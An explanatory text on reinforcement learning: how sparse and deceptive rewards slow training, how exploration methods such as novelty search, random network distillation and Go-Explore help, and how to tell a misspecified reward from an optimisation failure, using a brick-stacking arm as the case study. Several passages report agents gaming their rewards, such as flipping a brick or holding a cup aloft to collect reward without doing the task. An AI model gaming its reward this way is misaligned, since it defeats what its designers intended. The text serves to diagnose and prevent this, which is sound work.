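Laidlaw and colleagues explain many of these successes by asking how far ahead an agent must search before random play can tell it which action is best. Their measure is based on a simple algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy), which chooses one action at a time:

1. For every possible sequence of the next k actions, run m episodes that repeat the actions chosen so far, follow the sequence and then act at random.
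2. Average the returns for each sequence.
3. Keep the first action of the best sequence and move on to the next step.

This takes T²A^k m steps in total, or equivalently T²A^(k + log_A m). The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. It replaces the full episode length in the exponent.

For the lock that rewards only the complete code, GORP can do little better than try every ten-press sequence once, so k = 10, m = 1 and the effective horizon is about 10. For the lock that gives a reward at the end for each correct press, k = 1 and m = 16 are enough, so the effective horizon is at most 1 + log₄ 16 = 3. By the formula, GORP needs about 105 million presses for the first lock and 6,400 for the second.

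Even on the first lock, success rates under random play rank the buttons correctly. Random play succeeds with probability 4⁻⁹ after the right first press and never succeeds after a wrong one. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that in any tree-shaped task with a single right-or-wrong reward at the end, always choosing the action with the highest value under random play is optimal. The difficulty is measuring those values, which on the lock differ by only about four in a million.

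To test the effective horizon, Laidlaw and colleagues listed every state and transition in 155 deterministic environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen video-game benchmark and 33 MiniGrid grid worlds, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. They trained PPO and DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, for five million steps on each. In 104 environments, choosing the action with the highest value under random play was optimal. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of those (77%), but in only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

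The next table compares how well several measures predict the number of steps PPO would need. The typical error is the median factor by which the prediction was too high or too low. The last column gives the share of environments in which the measure correctly predicted whether PPO would find an optimal policy.

| Measure | What it depends on | Rank correlation | Typical error | Correct predictions |
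|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Number of possible action sequences | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Covering length | Episodes random play needs to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Effective planning window | How many steps ahead the agent must consider rewards | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Strategic exploration | Number of states, actions and steps | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
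| Effective horizon | Search depth and number of random episodes | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

Predicting success every time would have been right for 61% of the environments, so the effective horizon was a clear improvement for PPO. Its advantage was smaller for DQN. It was right 86% of the time, compared with 85% for two of the older measures, though it ranked the environments by difficulty better than they did (0.74 against at most 0.58). Laidlaw and colleagues chose the cut-off between success and failure to suit these same environments, so the accuracies would probably be lower on new ones.

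For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the worst-case estimate is more than 10²⁵ training steps, which is misleadingly high. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, and both algorithms solved the game in under 1.5 million training steps.

In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added randomness by giving each action a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous one. Their algorithm, SQIRL, replaces GORP's averages with a neural network's predictions. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those where both failed.

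The main practical drawback of the effective horizon is that calculating it normally requires a complete table of the environment. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) estimates it by random sampling, but only for small environments without randomness. The table also omits the form of the agent's observations. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) compared agents that received the same states either as short lists of numbers or as images. The form of the observations often mattered more than the difficulty calculated from the table. They tested older measures and not the effective horizon, but it ignores observations too.

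Other measures need no table, but they can be unreliable. In *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026) tested two that are based on how much a neural network's random weights affect its results. They ran 10,000 networks on simulated robot arms that had to reach a target. One measure rated an arm with two joints as easier to control than an arm with one, and the other rated a sparse reward as easier than a dense one.

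### From a success rate to a budget

A designer can get a cruder but more direct estimate from the policy that training will start from.

1. Run the starting policy for n episodes, with its usual exploration, and count the successes.
2. Divide the successes by n to estimate the success rate p. If there are none, use 3/n as an upper limit, with 95% confidence.
3. Calculate how many episodes the first success will take: 1/p on average, or 3/p for a 95% chance of at least one.
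4. Compare the result with the training budget.

The 3/p comes from the chance of at least one success in K episodes, 1 − (1 − p)^K. The same formula gives the chance that at least one of K answers sampled from a language model is correct. The estimates below are for a robot arm with a budget of 5,000 episodes.

| Starting success rate | Average wait for a success | Episodes for a 95% chance | Chance of any success within budget |
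|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 29 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,048,576 (the lock) | 1.05 million | 3.1 million | 0.5% |

These figures assume that the policy doesn't change before its first success. At 1 in 1,000, the arm will almost certainly succeed at least once, but the designer can expect only five successes at the starting rate. If an episode has 200 steps, each success strengthens all 200 actions, including the useless ones, and five successes may be too few to distinguish the useful actions from the rest. Learning from the first few successes may raise the success rate and bring more, but a budget that allows for only one or two is probably too small.

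A short test with no successes is only weak evidence that the agent won't find the reward. After 300 failures, the upper limit on p is 1%, so a budget of 5,000 episodes might produce 50 successes or none. It takes about 15,000 failures, three times the budget, to show that the budget would produce less than one success on average.

Testing each stage of the task separately takes fewer test episodes than testing the whole task. Suppose the arm picks up the cup once in 50 attempts. When episodes start with the cup in the gripper, the arm gets it over the shelf once in 100 attempts, and when they start with the cup over the shelf, the arm sets it down upright and lets go once in 20. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimated success rate of about 1 in 100,000 for the whole task. Seeing around ten successes at each stage takes only 1,700 test episodes. The estimate is approximate because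 the arm may reach a stage in a more awkward position than the designer chose for the test.

The estimate can be too pessimistic. An agent that explores systematically can open the clicking lock within 31 episodes, despite a random success rate of one in a million. Variety in the task can also help. In Vastola and Rajan's model, when the target's position varied greatly between episodes, the policy's weights grew temporarily during training, which widened its exploration. Learning time then grew polynomially instead of exponentially. A designer should therefore measure p across the full range of starting positions and goals, because the hardest layout alone may make p look too low. The estimate can also be too optimistic, for example if the policy becomes less random before it finds a success, or if other rewards lead it away from the goal.

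When the budget is too small, the same arithmetic can show whether some form of help is worth using. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) considers a language model that makes K attempts on its own and K_g attempts with hints. If s is the success rate with hints, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K (1 − s)^(K_g)

This is better than making every attempt without hints exactly when s is greater than p. Suppose an arm succeeds in 1 in 100,000 episodes, and starting closer to the goal raises the rate to 1 in 500. Using that start in half of the 5,000 episodes raises the chance of at least one success from 5% to 99%. The arm would still have to learn to succeed from its normal starting position.

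## Recognising a reward that first leads the agent the wrong way

Under a deceptive reward, the best policy is the one the designer wants, but early feedback leads the agent away from it. As a result, training lowers the agent's success rate, so the rate measured before training is no guide to the training budget.

### A small prize nearby and a large one far away

Suppose an agent starts each episode by going left or right. Going left immediately gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Going right leads to a sequence of 20 choices, each between a correct option and a wrong one. Any wrong choice ends the episode with no reward, and 20 correct choices earn a reward of 10.

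Going right is optimal, but an agent that chooses at random makes all 20 choices correctly with probability 2⁻²⁰. Going right is therefore worth 10 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.00001, to that agent, while going left is worth 1. Going right becomes better only once the agent makes each choice correctly more than 89% of the time, since 10 × 0.89²⁰ is about 1.

The ten-press lock was sparse but not deceptive, because random play ranks its buttons correctly. In the two-way example, random play ranks the wrong direction first, and measuring its results more precisely does not change that. GORP, the search procedure described earlier, would have to try every sequence of 18 moves before going right scored highest.

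A policy gradient makes the agent less likely to reach the far prize. Let p be the probability of going right. While going right is worth almost nothing, the exact gradient changes p at the rate −p²(1 − p)², which is the lock's equation with the sign reversed. If p starts at one half and the learning rate is 1, p falls to about 1 in 1,000 after 1,000 updates. The chance that an episode reaches the far prize therefore falls from 1 in 2 million to about 1 in a billion.

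Rewards often become deceptive when a designer tries to make them less sparse. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a household robot that must reach a coffee machine. A reward for arriving is sparse, so the designer might reward the robot for being close to the machine, measured in a straight line. That reward can lead the robot into a dead end, where every way out first takes it further from the machine.

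### When the discount makes left the right answer

A reward that arrives 20 steps later is multiplied by γ²⁰. With γ at 0.99, the far prize is worth about 8.2, so going right is still optimal and the reward is correct but deceptive. With γ at 0.85, the far prize is worth about 0.39, so going left is optimal under that reward and discount. The two directions have equal value when 10γ²⁰ equals 1, at a γ of about 0.89, and below that the reward is misspecified.

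The training curve looks the same with a discount factor of 0.99 or 0.85, because the agent goes left and collects 1 in both cases. Value iteration on the small model reveals the difference, returning "right" at 0.99 and "left" at 0.85. A designer who lowers the discount factor to make training steadier can therefore turn a reward that is hard to learn into one whose optimal policy is wrong.

*Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) finds a similar trap in choosing how much to explore. Its model has a near reward and a distant one. When the distant reward is eight steps away and five times as large, an agent that never explores does better than one that explores a little, but worse than one that explores moderately. A designer who raised the exploration rate from zero in small steps would stop at zero. The farther away the distant reward is, the larger it must be to make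 exploration worthwhile.

### Plateaus and local optima

A policy is at a local optimum if no small change improves it, although some very different policy is better. On a plateau, small changes improve the policy, but so slowly that training appears to have stopped. Training with policy gradients can lead to either situation.

A softmax policy keeps a score θ for each action in each state and chooses an action with probability proportional to e^θ. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* gives the gradient for each score:

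d(s) π(a|s) A(s,a) / (1 − γ)

Here d(*s*) is the discounted share of time the agent spends in state *s*, and A(*s*,*a*) is the advantage, or how much better action *a* is than the policy's average in that state. The agent is therefore slow to learn a good action if it seldom chooses that action or seldom reaches the state where it is available. In the two-way example, as the agent goes left more often, it learns less and less about the 20 choices on the right.

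Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, show how much the starting policy matters even with one state and exact gradients. In their example, three actions give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that starts with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% soon learns to choose the best action. A policy that starts with 1%, 5% and 94% needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best action.

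The swapped policy starts with an average reward of 0.149. The score of the best action rises by 0.01 × (1 − 0.149), or about 0.009 per unit of learning rate, while the score of the second-best rises by 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.149), or about 0.038. The policy therefore shifts towards the second-best action first. Mei and Osband (2026) explain why it then stays there in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. Suppose the probabilities of the best, second-best and worst actions have reached 1%, 97% and 2%. The worst action pulls the average reward down to 0.885, so the second-best action's reward of 0.9 is still above average. Because the agent chooses the second-best action so often, that action's score rises about 13 times as fast as the best action's.

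This is a plateau, not a local optimum. Mei and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a suitable learning rate, the policy's shortfall after t updates is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best action ever has during training. The policy always converges to the optimum eventually, but if c falls to 1 in 1,000, the guarantee is of no use for the first million updates.

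In this one-state problem, starting with equal probabilities avoids the trap. It is no protection on the chain of states described earlier, for which Li and colleagues prove that softmax policy gradient can need at least

(c₁/η) |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates, where η is the learning rate, |S| is the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are fixed constants. The exponent itself grows exponentially as γ approaches 1. However, the theorem applies only when the number of states is at least on the order of (1 − γ)⁻⁶, which is a trillion when γ is 0.99.

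True local optima can arise when actions share parameters, as they do in a neural network. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025), a study of policies trained on logged data, proves that the number of local optima can grow exponentially with the number of actions, even when there is only one situation and the rewards are not random.

A common remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random. Mei and colleagues prove that it makes convergence much faster, though the final policy remains somewhat random. Mei and Osband instead reduce the weight of updates from actions that did worse than average, especially rare ones, which lets the policy escape the same bad start far sooner. They also construct a case with shared parameters in which their method converges to an inferior policy, although it beat the standard gradient in their neural network test. Neither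 remedy is enough for the two-way example. An entropy bonus can stop the agent from abandoning the right-hand side, but the agent must still guess 20 choices correctly before it sees the prize.

### What deception looks like in a training run

The return typically rises early and then levels off well below the best possible, and runs with different random seeds settle on the same inferior behaviour. In the two-way example, the average return starts at 0.5, climbs to 1 and stays there. If the reward is only sparse, the return instead stays at zero from the start, though a run with a lucky seed may improve while the others do not.

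Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, made a reward deceptive by adding a small penalty. Their agent had to find and remember an invisible path across a grid, and each step off the path sent it back to the start. With a reward of 1 for success, five kinds of network with memory succeeded in 14–20% of test episodes. The researchers then penalised each step off the path by 1/128. This leaves the best policy unchanged, because an agent that knows the path never incurs the penalty. But an agent still looking for the path incurs it constantly, and can raise its return from below zero to zero by giving up the search. With the penalty, all five networks had an average success rate of zero over ten seeds.

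A flat curve could also mean that the agent has reached the reward's true optimum. To check, the designer can script one good episode and calculate its discounted return. In the two-way example with γ at 0.99, the scripted episode scores 8.2 against the agent's 1, so the reward already favours the scripted route over going left. With γ at 0.85, the scripted episode scores only 0.39, so the designer needs to change the reward or the discount.

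Changes that usually help training may make it harder for a misled agent to recover. In *Reward Inflation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) improved average scores on Atari games by 11.5% by slowly scaling up all rewards during training. Scaling gives recent experience more weight, but an agent that has settled on going left has little recent experience of anything else. They note that scaling may hurt performance when rewards are deceptive.

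### Searching for new behaviour

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, proposed ignoring the misleading score altogether. Their method, novelty search, evolves a population of neural networks:

1. Run each network and record a description of what it did, such as where a robot ended up.
2. Score each network by its average distance from the most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past discoveries.
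3. Add sufficiently new behaviours to the archive.
4. Breed from the networks with the highest novelty scores, and stop when one happens to reach the goal.

They compared novelty search in a maze with ordinary evolution, which scored each robot by how close it finished to the goal. That score is correct because it is highest at the goal, but dead ends near the goal also score well. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, using about 35,000 trials on average when it succeeded. Selecting by closeness solved it in three runs and selecting at random in four, so the closeness score was no better than no guidance.

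Novelty search worked partly because the walls limited what a robot could do. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could always find a new place to stop in the empty space outside, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Selecting robots by their closeness to the goal did no better, solving it in 2 runs. Novelty search also depends on the designer choosing a useful description of behaviour. When the description was only the distance from the goal, it solved the original maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because it treated robots at the same distance as the same even if they were in quite different places.

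### Paying the agent for unfamiliar states

Most later methods keep the task reward and add a bonus for unfamiliar states. Visit counts are little use with camera images or game screens, so these methods need another measure of familiarity.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and the predictor learns to reproduce its output on the screens the agent has seen. The bonus for a screen *x* is the predictor's squared error:

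‖predictor(x) − target(x)‖²

The predictor's error is small on screens like those it has trained on and usually larger on new ones. An older kind of bonus rewards errors in predicting what happens next, which can attract an agent to anything random, such as a television showing static. Burda and colleagues saw this in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Their test setup sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent in a doorway could not predict which room it would be in next and learned to go back and forth between the two rooms. The random target network avoids this problem because its output for a given screen is always the same.

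Montezuma's Revenge was a standard test of exploration. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then a platform, climb down again, avoid an enemy and climb another ladder to get the first reward, a key. DQN, which explored by taking random actions, scored 0 after 200 million frames. Random network distillation averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for PPO without an exploration bonus and 4,753 for an average person.

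The game's rewards are also deceptive. The first level has six doors but only four keys, and each key opens one door. To finish the level, the player must save two keys for the last two doors, which means leaving two easier doors shut even though opening them gives an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues found that their bonus was too small to make up for the lost reward, and their agent seldom got past this point.

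### Going back before exploring

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that bonuses often fail for two reasons. An agent may use up the bonus near one promising area, wander off and forget how to get back. Or it may try to return, but the random actions it takes in order to explore make it fail on the way. Their method, Go-Explore, separates returning from exploring:

1. Keep an archive of the situations reached so far, grouping similar ones into cells, with the best known route to each.
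2. Choose a cell, favouring promising ones such as those the agent has seldom visited.
3. Return to it without exploring, for example by restoring a saved state of the simulator.
4. Explore from there, for instance with 100 random actions.
5. Add any new cells, and replace old routes where the agent has found better ones.
6. Use the best routes as demonstrations to train a policy that can cope with randomness.

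In the two-way example, the archive would keep each correct choice, so the agent would never have to repeat the earlier guesses. Even if it picked saved states at random, it would reach the far prize within about 460 tries on average, compared with 2 million for random play from the start. Going left gives a reward sooner, but the archive would still grow on the right.

| Method | What the agent had | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
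|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Task reward only | 2,497 | 0 |
| Random network distillation | A bonus for unfamiliar screens | 8,152 | −3 |
| Go-Explore | Saved states; cells based on screen images | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore with a learned return policy | Cells based on room, position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, keys and level | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Go-Explore | Saved states; the same room-based cells | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
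| Average person | | 4,753 | about 6,460 |

An earlier version, described in *Go-Explore* (2019), had already averaged 666,474 on Montezuma's Revenge with room-based cells. The table does not compare learning algorithms on equal terms. A physical robot cannot be restored to a saved state, and defining cells by room and position gives the agent information about which differences matter. That information alone raised the score about fortyfold.

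Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that was rewarded only for putting an object on a particular one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. An agent with a count-based bonus, which used the same cells as Go-Explore, also found none. This agent received bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. Go-Explore found successful routes to every shelf with a fiftieth of the experience, and the policies trained on those routes succeeded in 99% of trials.

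These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the methods remain in use. *TopoExplore* (2026) tests a new exploration signal against Go-Explore on both games. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) applies the same cycle to language-model agents, using the model to judge which saved state is worth returning to. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies the prediction-error bonus, drawing the target output from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent. Other researchers use novelty rewards with pretrained robot policies.

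### When the bonus becomes the distraction

Adding a novelty bonus to a correct reward can make the total reward misspecified. Suppose the two-way example also has a flickering screen that the agent can watch for ever, and that the bonus for watching never falls below 0.1 per step. With γ at 0.99, watching is worth at least 0.1/(1 − 0.99), or 10, which is more than the far prize is worth. Bonuses that resist random noise can also distract the agent. After collecting the rewards it could reliably get, Burda and colleagues' agent often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because it had rarely experienced such danger.

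Maximising an exploration bonus doesn't always produce good exploration either. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) built a simple environment to test four kinds of bonus: visit counts, prediction error, information gain and empowerment, which rewards an agent for having influence over its future. For a version of each, they found a policy that maximised the bonus but was less informative than another available policy. They also gave conditions under which such bonuses work, so the result is a reason not to rely on them everywhere.

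Malegaonkar and colleagues measured both the benefit and the harm on their invisible path. The bonus in the next table, E3B, rewards observations that differ from earlier ones in the same episode. The table's ranges cover the five networks with memory.

| Reward | Success without bonus | Success with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for success | 14–20% | 17–63% |
| The same, minus a small charge for leaving the path | 0% | 17–58% |
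| The same, plus a tiny payment for revisiting known squares | 2–7% | 18–62% |
| The same, plus a payment for progress along the path | 26–75% | 18–65% |

With the bonus, the agents overcame both deceptive rewards (second and third rows). But it made four of the five networks worse when the reward already guided the agent along the path. It also did little for the two older designs, which seemed unable to remember the path well enough to use what they had found.

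Converting a bonus into potential-based shaping can keep it from changing the goal. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) do this in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* for bonuses that change during training. In two grid worlds, their conversion stopped agents from settling on inferior policies and sometimes sped up learning. It cannot guarantee that most empowerment bonuses leave the goal unchanged, because those bonuses depend on what the agent will do later.

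A designer can also fade the bonus to zero, so that the last part of training uses only the task reward. In *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the reward, which is even simpler than a bonus, and fade it out. They argue that measuring novelty adds little early in training, because almost every state is new then. The noise helped agents escape local optima in several simulated robot tasks.

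Fading out the bonus restores the original optimum, but the agent may not be close enough to benefit. In the two-way example with γ at 0.99, the agent must make each choice correctly about 90% of the time before going right is worth more than going left. If the bonus disappears before then, the task reward will lead the agent back to the left.

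## Finding out why training failed, with a robot arm that stacks bricks

An agent's behaviour often doesn't reveal whether the reward or the learning is at fault. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a teaching tool in which an agent on a grid can end its episode by entering a pit. If the pit's reward is 20, entering it is the best policy, and Q-learning finds that policy with all ten random seeds. If the pit's reward is below about 7.8, entering it is a mistake, but a badly trained agent may still enter it. The tool's creators at first mistook such a case for reward hacking.

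Value iteration distinguishes the two faults on a small grid. In larger tasks, the designer can work through these steps instead:

1. Log the true task metric at every evaluation, separately from the return.
2. Score a known good trajectory, meaning a recorded episode that does the task well, under the training reward. If it beats the learned policy's return, optimisation has failed. If the learned policy scores at least as high yet fails the task, the reward is misspecified.
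3. Start episodes near the goal and leave the reward unchanged. If the agent now learns, its main difficulty was reaching the reward.
4. Change the random seed, then the scale of the reward, then the algorithm, one at a time. If one of these changes is enough, the reward was learnable all along.

### Comparing the agent with a good example

Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, calls step 2 the Optimization Verification test. His example is a program that learns to land a helicopter with its engine off, but lands more roughly than a human pilot. If the pilot's landing earns a higher reward, the designer should work on the learning algorithm, because it failed to find a landing that the reward function already scores higher. Otherwise, the designer should work on the reward. The pilot only has to land better than the program, not perfectly. Ng's lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine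 Learning*, add an earlier check of the simulator, which is at fault if the policy flies well in simulation but not on the real helicopter.

The test needs both the return and the task metric, and published work often omits one of them. Knox and colleagues reviewed driving papers and examined eight with shaped rewards in detail. Only three of the eight reported the return. Without the return, a reader cannot tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from poor optimisation.

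The test can wrongly classify a correct reward as misspecified if the good example is slow. Suppose a robot arm has 150 steps to put one brick on top of another. It gets 0.25 for each step on which it holds the brick in the air and 1 for each step on which the bricks are stacked. A person steering the arm lifts the brick at step 80 and stacks it at step 130, for a return of 12.5 + 20 = 32.5. A learned policy lifts the brick at step 20 and holds it until the end, which also returns 32.5. The reward is at fault by Ng's rule, even though lifting the brick at step 20 and stacking it at step 50 would return 107.5.

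To avoid this problem, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's own episode with a version that changes only the undesirable part. Here, the designer would keep the quick lift and replace the long hold with a stack. The designer should calculate both returns with the discount factor from training and, if the environment is random, average each over many episodes.

The test can also miss a misspecified reward. If the good example scores higher than the agent, the agent could do better, but some unwanted behaviour may score as high as the good example or higher. For instance, the cup's height reward gives an untrained arm 0 and a correctly shelved cup 1, so the test detects an optimisation failure but not the loophole of holding the cup in the air. The designer should therefore also score some invented examples of cheating, and repeat the test after every repair.

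A reward that has passed the test may still fail after more training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that corrects faulty rewards using preferences between episodes. Training for longer on the corrected reward did no harm in simulated traffic and pandemic tasks, but it eventually worsened true performance in a glucose-monitoring task.

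### Whether the agent ever found good behaviour

When the good example scores higher than the agent, the agent may never have found anything similar, or may have found it and failed to learn from it. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, distinguishes these cases by comparing the agent's average return with that of its best episodes. In an environment without randomness, the designer can replay the best sequence of actions. For environments with randomness, Berseth averages the top 5% of episodes. A small gap between the average and the best suggests that the agent needs to explore more, and a large gap suggests that it needs to learn more from what it finds.

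Berseth found that the best experience was typically two to three times as good as the learned policy. In Montezuma's Revenge, DQN's average score stayed near zero even though its best episodes scored much higher. Adding random network distillation, the novelty bonus described earlier, raised the scores of DQN and PPO but also widened the gap between the best experience and the learned policy.

Part of the gap between a policy's best episodes and its average can be luck. If the environment is so random that no policy can succeed more than half the time, a policy that reaches that limit will still score twice its average in its top 5% of episodes. Berseth also found gaps in games without randomness, so luck in the environment is not the whole explanation. The agent's random exploration can also lower its average. In a simplified version of the game Breakout, DQN scored close to its best episodes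 once it stopped taking random actions.

### Four rewards for stacking bricks

An early robotics experiment shows how these tests work on a harder problem. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The policy controlled the speed of six arm joints and three fingers, and received the positions of the bricks as numbers rather than camera images. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds.

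The learning algorithm was a version of DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient). DDPG trains a Q-function, a network that predicts the return from taking each action in each state, and adjusts the policy towards actions with higher predictions. Popov and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four rewards:

| Reward | What the arm received on each step | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 1.0 if the bricks were stacked | Nothing |
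| Grasp | The same, plus 0.25 if the first brick was at least 3 cm above the table | To grasp, very slowly |
| Reach and grasp | The same, plus 0.125 if the point between the fingertips was close to the first brick | To grasp much sooner, but not to stack |
| Full | The same, plus distance terms: 0 to 0.125 for nearing the first brick and, while holding it, 0.25 to 0.5 for nearing its place on the second | To stack |

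We can apply step 2 to these rewards with two invented episodes. In both, the arm reaches the brick at step 20 and lifts it at step 30. It then either stacks the brick at step 60 or holds it in the air until the end. If each step pays only for the most advanced stage reached, the undiscounted returns are:

| Episode | Success only | Grasp | Reach and grasp | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks the brick | 90 | 97.5 | 98.75 | 99 to 109 |
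| Holds the brick | 0 | 30 | 31.25 | 31 to 64 |

Stacking scores far higher than just grasping a brick under all four rewards, so the arms that stalled at grasping had failed to optimise their reward. The full reward gives more than the others for just holding the brick, yet it was the only one with which the arm learned to stack from the usual starting positions. Its distance terms increased the reward with each small movement towards the second brick, whereas under the other rewards the arm got nothing more after grasping until it happened to complete the stack.

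Training with the full reward solved the task in fewer than 10 million steps, equivalent to less than 10 hours on 16 robots. Popov and colleagues' policy stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 test episodes from random starting positions.

### Mistakes in the shaped rewards

Popov and colleagues made several mistakes before they arrived at a reward that worked. One was to measure the brick's height from the wrong point on the brick. The arm learned to flip the brick over, which raised that point and triggered the grasping reward without a proper grasp. The reward was misspecified for grasping, but it could still have been correct for the whole task, because a completed stack gave four times as much reward per step.

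In another case, the arm learned from the reaching and grasping rewards to hold the brick in a way that was unsuitable for stacking. These rewards were the same for a suitable grip as for an unsuitable one, and the difference only mattered when the arm tried to stack.

The arm also sometimes held on to the brick because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Suppose 90 steps remain and the arm gets nothing for 10 steps while it places the brick. With the values in the table, holding the brick returns 90 × 0.25 = 22.5, and a successful stack returns 80. If a failed attempt returns nothing, trying to stack is worthwhile only if the arm succeeds more than 28% of the time. The reward in this example is deceptive, not misspecified, because a skilled arm should stack but one that is still learning gets a higher return by holding on. The designer could keep giving the grasping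 reward during placement, or let the arm practise stacking separately until its success rate is high enough.

### Starting closer to the goal

For step 3, Popov and colleagues kept the rewards and changed where episodes began. At first, some episodes began as usual with both bricks on the table, and others began from a single hand-set position with the first brick already in the gripper. This improved the results with all three shaped rewards, and even the grasp reward now produced some agents that could stack. With the success-only reward, the arm still learned nothing.

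The next experiment started episodes at many points along successful trajectories by having a previously trained controller perform the task for a random number of steps before the learning agent took over. With the success-only reward, every agent now learned to stack reliably within one million steps, equivalent to less than an hour on 16 robots. The reward had therefore been good enough from the start, and the arm had failed because it could not reach the states that earned the reward.

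The comparison has two limitations. Popov and colleagues also shortened the training episodes from 150 steps to 50, although they still tested the agents on 150-step episodes. The method also needed a controller that could already do the task, and the million steps don't include those used to train it. Popov and colleagues suggest that a human demonstrator could replace the controller.

Training with two starting positions probably failed because of the gap between them. Even an arm that could stack a brick already in its gripper would have to discover how to pick one up from the table, with no reward along the way. When episodes start all along a trajectory, the arm can learn the last few movements first and then work backwards in small steps. Step 3 can therefore mislead, since a designer who stopped there might have concluded that the success-only reward could not teach the task.

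Step 3 can mislead in the other direction if the agent succeeds only from the easier starts. The designer should therefore measure success from the normal starting position, as Popov and colleagues did.

### Changing the seed and the algorithm

If even one seed succeeds, the reward is learnable with the current algorithm, though perhaps not reliably. Comparing two set-ups takes more runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the same algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average results differed significantly (p = 0.0016). A designer who ran five seeds before changing a reward and five afterwards could easily mistake such a difference for the effect of the change.

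Different implementations of an algorithm can also give very different results. Henderson and colleagues ran three published versions of TRPO, a policy-gradient method, on HalfCheetah with the same network design and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. With PPO, switching to a larger network lowered the score from 2,201 to −1,180.

In Popov and colleagues' experiments, whether the arm learned could depend on the number of network updates per step of experience. They tested this on an easier task in which the arm started with the brick in its gripper and was rewarded only for stacking it. With one update per step, the arm had made no visible progress after a million steps, but with 40, the first successful policies appeared after 200,000. The reward was the same in both cases, so a designer who had tried only one update per step might have wrongly blamed the reward.

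### Changing the scale of the reward

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so if it changes the results, the cause must be in the learning. Henderson and colleagues found that DDPG failed to learn HalfCheetah when they multiplied the rewards by less than 0.01. The effect varied between environments and with the use of layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a standard range. Rescaling only one part of a reward, however, such as the thirst penalty described earlier, can change the goal.

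A badly scaled reward can produce results that look like reward hacking. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes an agent that adjusts the settings of an evolutionary search program while the program runs. With the original reward, the program tended to take longer to finish the more the agent trained. More random exploration helped little, but scaling the reward let the agent learn as expected. Logging the return and the metric separately helps identify such cases. If the return rises while the metric gets worse, the reward is probably misspecified. If both get worse, the learning is more likely at fault.

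*Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) compares two sets of dense rewards for Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. A new set (V2) had replaced the original (V1) without clear documentation. For picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, the V1 reward peaks at around 1,200 per step and the V2 reward at 10. The next table gives success rates for three methods that each train one agent on ten tasks at once.

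| Method | V1 rewards | V2 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| PaCo | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 61.4% | 83.2% |

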